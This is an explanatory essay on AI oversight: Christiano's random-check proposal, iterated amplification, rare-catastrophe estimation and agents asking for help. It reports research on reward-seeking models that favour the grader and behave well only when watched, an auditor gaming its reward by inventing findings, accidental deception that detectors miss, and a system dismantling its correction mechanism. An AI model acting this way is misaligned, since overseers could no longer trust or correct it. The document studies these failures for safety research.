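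The trend also appeared in trivial matters of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. The versions differed much less when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other. Højmark and colleagues also ran the test on another model, gpt-oss-120b. Training it to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

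In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The difference might come from how much reinforcement learning each model received or how varied it was, but one failed replication isn't enough evidence to tell.

There is a theoretical reason to expect variety to matter. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level *z* after one round of selection by reward *r* is

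Δ*z̄* = Cov(*r*, *z*) / *r̄*.

A trait that correlates with high reward becomes more common, even if nobody rewards the trait itself. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and these attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If each attempt's influence on the next round is proportional to its reward, the share of attempts with this trait rises to about 11.8% after one round and passes half after 13. In the paper's experiment with a small artificial policy, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, as expected, while those that correlated negatively declined, and a trait that never appeared in any attempt could not spread.

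Thinking about the grader helps in almost any task, whereas a trick for one kind of puzzle helps only with that kind. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework could be used to test arguments like this one.

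This matters for Christiano's proposal because his system is supposed to predict what the overseer would say and act on it, which makes it a reward-seeker by design under the definition Højmark and colleagues use. Meinke warns that competent reward-seekers behave well under oversight but stop once they expect the grader to be absent, hackable or imperfect. Unpredictable checks help with an absent grader, since the model can't tell which decisions will earn a reward. But if the grader is imperfect, the model will exploit its flaws on every decision, checked or not, so the proposal then depends on the quality of the ground truth.

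### Making the judge stronger

Christiano's reply is to improve the judge along with the system. In 2016 he set out a procedure called ALBA, an early version of what he later called *iterated amplification*.

1. A person trains a weak agent, using only their own judgment to label its behavior.
2. The person receives many copies of that agent as assistants and plenty of time. Together they form a stronger overseer than the person alone. This step is *amplification*.
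3. The stronger overseer labels the behavior of a new agent, which learns to do well by its standards.
4. Copies of the new agent replace the old assistants, and the process repeats.

Suppose an agent recommends that a company buy one of its suppliers. A person with half an hour to judge the recommendation can't read all the contracts. But they can ask one copy of an AI assistant to summarize the contracts, another to check the accounts and a third to look for the strongest reasons against the purchase, then have further copies check their findings. This could help with informed oversight, because the arguments against an action no longer have to come from the agent that proposed it.

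Training a new agent at each stage limits the human work and compute needed for each judgment. Suppose a person splits a question among ten people, each of whom splits their part among ten more, and so on for four levels. If everyone spends half an hour, a single judgment takes 11,111 people and about 5,600 hours. Under amplification, the person at the top instead consults ten copies of the agent from the previous stage, which replace everyone below. The new agent then learns to approximate the result using only the compute needed to run one model.

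Even so, each label is expensive, so amplification needs counterfactual oversight, which requires labels only rarely. If a system could learn from 750 reviews by lawyers instead of 7,500, the same $1.5 million would allow $2,000 per review, enough for half an hour of human time and $1,800 of computing for the assistants. If all 10 million decisions needed labels, that budget would allow 15 cents per decision.

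Amplification could still fail even if every label were affordable. Some judgments may not divide into parts that assistants can handle separately. Small errors may also build up from one stage to the next. If each stage preserved 99% of what mattered about the original person's judgment, only about 60% would be left after 50 stages. Christiano hopes each overseer can catch and correct its assistants' faults, so that errors don't accumulate. But the assistants are also trained models and may have learned to please whoever graded them.

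### Whether assisted judges keep up

Christiano still included random checks in the basic plan he described in December 2022, in a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. The plan was to sample an AI's decisions at random and have people evaluate them with the help of AI assistants. If the evaluations are good enough that any action the AI knows people would reject gets a low reward, training should favor an AI that tries to act well. He saw two main ways for this to fail. The assistants address the first, that the evaluations might not be good enough, but not the second, that the AI might behave well in training only to pursue other aims later.

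Alfour argued that if the overseers could judge plans covering a day but the AI learned to plan years ahead, it might propose something disastrous that they would approve. Christiano replied that this skipped the important step, because whatever allowed the AI to plan further ahead should also improve the assistants. He asked for an example of a mechanism that would help one and not the other. In his design, both would be parts of the same model and learn from the same data. Alfour expected the AI to pick up new ways of thinking by acting in the world, and doubted that the assistants' evaluations would carry over to them.

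Christiano makes the stronger case on the narrow point, since shared training gives the assistants access to much of what the planner learns. But the assistants may not use that knowledge to answer questions honestly. Christiano acknowledged this, and said his own research concentrated on cases where the planner has implicit knowledge that the assistant does not use in its answers.

Experiments on AI assistants have had mixed results. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover behaviors that the researchers had planted in those models' instructions. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the more powerful Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms. This is encouraging for amplification, which needs assistants that can be trained to find problems.

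However, Rosu and Wang's first two attempts failed because the auditor gamed its reward. When they scored each investigation separately, it learned to invent alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, and they had to include harmless models to keep false alarms low. So the auditor had the same problem it was meant to solve, and people had to notice and fix it. Rosu and Wang also cite earlier work in which auditing systems already in use largely failed against models trained to resist them.

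Tools that catch deception deliberately trained into a model may miss deception that training produces by accident. Wen and colleagues tested a detector based on a model's internal activity. An earlier version had almost perfectly spotted a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code. But the detector did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

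Assistants are harder to test on questions without known answers. Rosu and Wang knew which behaviors they had planted, and Wen and colleagues knew which programs were faulty, so both teams could tell when an auditor or a detector was wrong. But if an overseer asks an assistant which of two AI safety research proposals is better, experts may disagree, and it may take years to find out who was right.

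Christiano's answer to Alfour depends on assistants becoming better judges as the underlying models improve. On a question like this one, an overseer could mistake a more persuasive assistant for a more accurate one.

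## Rare, irreversible errors that random checks miss

Even an overseer who is never fooled can only judge the decisions they see. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is disastrous, so that 10 million decisions include about 1,000 disasters. If the overseer checks 100 decisions at random, the chance of seeing at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

The checked decisions are still representative on average, but 100 clean checks are only good evidence that the disaster rate is below about 3%, which would allow up to 300,000 disasters. For a 95% chance of catching even one, the overseer would have to check about 30,000 decisions. At half an hour each, that would take 15,000 hours, and the system would already have acted by then.

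### Predicting the objection

Christiano's system has some protection on the decisions nobody checks, because it predicts the overseer's judgment before every action. It can learn that the overseer would object to a disaster without first causing one. Christiano argues that even a very vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed.

This protection fails if the overseer wouldn't object, for instance because the system has misled them. It also fails if the situation is so unusual that the prediction is wrong. And a system may have learned that an action is dangerous without using that information when it acts.

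Language model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, sometimes fail to act on information they have. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* that agents often recognize a command that deletes everything on a computer as dangerous when asked, but may miss the same kind of risk during a task or even run such a command. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* that agents in simple grid worlds also often represented the relevant information more reliably than they acted on it.

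Tang and colleagues then added a verifier that criticizes each proposed action. It works from an abstract description because models recognize risks more easily that way. The verifier's task is close to predicting an overseer's objection, and adding it reduced risky actions by 55.3%. If it worked equally well on the 1,000 disasters above, about 450 would still happen.

### Mistakes at the worst moment

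In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano argues that a learning system never stops making mistakes, because even a thorough developer's training data will miss some features of the world. Learning theory can often limit the total number of mistakes but gives little information about when they will happen. Christiano therefore wanted systems that could survive a few failures even at the worst possible moments.

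Random checks make rare errors harder to correct, because a learner only corrects the mistakes it gets feedback on. If the overseer labels 1% of decisions, the learner makes 100 bad decisions on average before one is labeled bad. If the overseer labels one decision in 100,000, a disaster that happens once in 10,000 decisions would go uncorrected for about a billion decisions on average.

In another of Christiano's examples, an AI has to say whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, the overseer asks the same question about each half of the range and rewards the original answer if all three answers are consistent. The overseer then picks one half at random and repeats the process until only one number is left, which a person can check by hand. If the AI's only mistake is about whether 1 is prime, its final answer will still be wrong, but the check will reach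 1 only about once in 8,000 attempts. Christiano concludes that the process needs a way to direct the learner's attention to the cases most likely to be surprising.

He admits that his reasons for expecting badly timed errors are strange. Training might, for example, select a model that performs well only because good performance helps it survive, and that behaves differently once it finds another way to survive. Continued training penalizes the model for every such lapse, so there can't be many, but this is reassuring only if people can recover from each one.

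### Looking for catastrophes in advance

On 28 May 2016, Christiano defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people won't accept it happening even once. His example was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He proposed training on invented situations, so that the system could make its worst mistakes before it acted in the world. A judge would read records of what the system saw and did, and mark any in which it made a catastrophic decision in a plausible situation.

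With unlimited computing and judging, a developer could test the system in every possible situation and train it on each failure until none were left. Because this is impossible, *adversarial training* uses a second AI to invent situations that make the first one fail. Before each real episode, the second AI gets a fixed number of attempts. If an attempt succeeds, it becomes a training example for the first AI, and the count restarts. The first AI acts in the world only after a full set of attempts has failed.

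Christiano saw serious problems with this approach and didn't think it could work on its own. A commenter also pointed out that it assumes some policy can avoid catastrophe in every environment. Such a policy may not exist if the judge looks only at outcomes, because some environments would produce a disaster whatever the system did. So the judge has to consider whether the decision was unreasonable.

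The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes other gaps in testing. Users may try things that the testers didn't, attackers may search harder, and a capable AI may behave well when it suspects a test. The center therefore wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an example. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if the features tend to occur together, this estimate could be far too low.

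So far, extrapolating from a language model's internal activity hasn't beaten *importance sampling*, which concentrates on inputs likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for having favored them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) found that importance sampling gave better estimates on small language models, and that both methods beat plain random sampling.

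Newer methods estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. Suppose 1% of attempts get partway to a harmful output, 1% of those get closer and 1% of those produce it. Multiplying these rates gives an overall probability of one in a million, which a tester can estimate from a few thousand tries by concentrating on the attempts that got furthest at each stage. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this kind of multiplication to study probabilities as low as one in a billion. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead shifts sampling toward partly written responses whose internal activity suggests that a failure is coming.

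Developers can also try to forecast risks on queries they haven't tested. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), risk estimates for 30% of 7,725 queries reliably predicted how bad the worst of the remaining queries would be. But these were all paraphrases of 309 queries, so the two parts may have been very similar. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) likewise depends on past queries being representative of future ones. These methods could find many disasters that 100 random checks would miss, but they need an automatic way to recognize a disaster, and they are weakest in new situations.

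### When no single decision matters much

In 2021, Christiano separated the problem of catastrophes from that of giving an AI a good objective. He called a setting *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In such a setting, a system may behave badly for a while after the world changes, but retraining corrects it before the damage becomes serious.

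His formal goal is for the AI's total performance to fall short of an aligned model's by at most

O(ρ*k*√*T*).

- *T* is the number of decisions the AI makes.
- ρ is the largest difference that any single decision can make, assuming the AI acts well afterward.
- *k* is the delay before the AI can learn from a decision. If *k* is 100, the developer can train it on everything up to decision 1,000 before it makes decision 1,100.
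- O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

Suppose a decision can cost at most $1, the delay is 100 decisions and the constant in the bound is 1. The total loss is then at most about $316,000 over 10 million decisions, or three cents per decision. Over a billion decisions, it is at most $3.2 million, or 0.3 cents per decision. The average loss approaches zero because the bound grows only with the square root of the number of decisions.

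Suppose one decision can destroy a company worth $1 billion. Then ρ is $1 billion, and the limit for 10 million decisions is about $316 trillion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so the formula doesn't rule out losing everything on the first day.

The bound also weakens when labels are rare. If the overseer labels a random fraction *x* of decisions, any limit on the expected loss over the labeled decisions implies a limit 1/*x* times as large over all decisions. The standard proof applies only to a simple class of learning problems that excludes neural networks. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly and says the experiments he knows of are consistent with this.

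Low-stakes decisions can still add up to a disaster. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI is doing, they may approve every step while their situation steadily gets worse. Retraining wouldn't help, because they would never give the labels needed to correct the AI.

### Unusual inputs and correlated errors

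Christiano defended retraining in a 2018 online discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argued that a trained system will misbehave on special inputs that look ordinary to it, much as image classifiers can mislabel a picture after a tiny change. He argued that a powerful AI would keep producing such inputs itself, because any plan that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random plan.

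Christiano replied that the developer can train on those unusual inputs. When the system produces new ones, the developer trains on them too, and the system's performance recovers. He agreed that this doesn't work if even a few failures are unacceptable, for example if a system responds to a new situation by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. For those cases, he hoped to train a model to stay very far from anything irreversible. This might be much easier than learning everything people want, because the model wouldn't have to know exactly where the danger begins.

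Another commenter doubted that developers could separate avoiding catastrophes from the rest of a big task, such as helping to prevent a nuclear war. Splitting the task into many small decisions helps if the errors are independent. If five copies of an AI vote and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about once in 100,000 votes. But if they all share the same false belief, the vote could still fail 1% of the time. The commenter thought correlated errors were more likely. Christiano conceded that he had spoken carelessly and that the risk of catastrophe can't be separated from the task.

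Rare, irreversible errors are a serious problem for counterfactual oversight because a single predictor makes every decision. Its mistakes are likely to be correlated, and many copies of it could make the same mistake before the overseer labels any instance of it.

### Asking for help

A system could avoid some of these mistakes by asking the overseer before it acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can either choose an action or ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. If μₜ is the agent's chance of avoiding one at step *t*, given that none has happened yet, its chance of getting through all *T* steps is

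μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

This product is much stricter than an average. An agent with a one-in-a-million risk at every step has only about a one-in-22,000 chance of getting through 10 million steps.

They prove that, in general, an agent must keep asking the mentor for help at a rate that never falls to zero. Otherwise, in the worst case, it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many groups, where learning the safe action in one group gives the agent no information about the others. If there are many more groups than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

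Plaut and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question and the total risk it adds to the mentor's own both go to zero as the number of steps grows.

- The mentor follows a learnable policy from a class the agent knows. If the mentor approves every purchase below a fixed amount, the agent can gradually work out the amount. The purchases also have to vary somewhat at random, because an adversary who could set each price exactly could keep picking prices the agent is unsure about.
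- What is safe in one case is probably safe in a similar one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the agent needs a way of describing the spots that treats them as different.
- The mentor is almost always safe, or the guarantee is worth little. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent may have about the same chance.
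- The mentor answers before the agent acts. A surgeon has to take over before the robot makes the cut.

The algorithm still asks the mentor some questions at random, as with Christiano's coin, which limits how many mistakes the agent makes. It also asks whenever a case differs too much from those the mentor has already answered, which limits how much risk each mistake can add. If the agent makes 1,000 mistakes and each adds at most a one-in-a-million risk, the total added risk is at most 0.1%.

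The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to doing the job well. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's even if some actions have permanent effects and it never gets to start again. But the number of questions can grow roughly as

*T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)),

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, this allows about 180,000 questions in 10 million decisions if *n* is 1, and 4.8 million if *n* is 10. With ten dimensions, the formula doesn't reach a 1% query rate until about 10⁴⁴ decisions. The researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, though starting with existing data could reduce the number of questions considerably. It also has to recognize unfamiliar cases perfectly, which nobody knows how to do.

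*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) avoids measuring similarity. Its agent keeps many possible models of the person it imitates and asks for help when the most plausible ones disagree. Suppose three models give a 90%, 70% and 60% chance that the person would buy something. The agent uses the lowest estimate for each action, so it has a 60% chance of buying, a 10% chance of declining and a 30% chance of asking the person.

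A proof shows that the agent asks less and less often and that, with high probability, events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the agent. However, the proven limit on the agent's risk falls much more slowly than the person's own risk. In a toy simulation of a travel agency with very demanding clients, the agent asked about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. But one of the roughly half a million models the agent could choose from was exactly right, and no list of models is likely to include an exact description of a real person.

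In both methods, the system chooses when to ask, whereas Christiano's coin flip selects cases regardless of how dangerous or unfamiliar they are. As with active learning, developers still need random checks for measurement. Asking before acting also gives up much of the time saved by counterfactual oversight. Even 180,000 questions would take 90,000 hours at half an hour each, compared with 50 hours for 100 random checks, and the system would have to wait for every answer.

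Language models can already do a simple version of this. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and smart locks. The instructions left out important details. Telling the models they could quit raised average safety by 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

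The results varied widely between models. With the stricter instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its safety score fell slightly. Another language model assigned the scores. Average helpfulness was already low, so quitting could reduce it only slightly. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark focused on ambiguous instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how often these models would interrupt ordinary work or whether a person could answer them in time.
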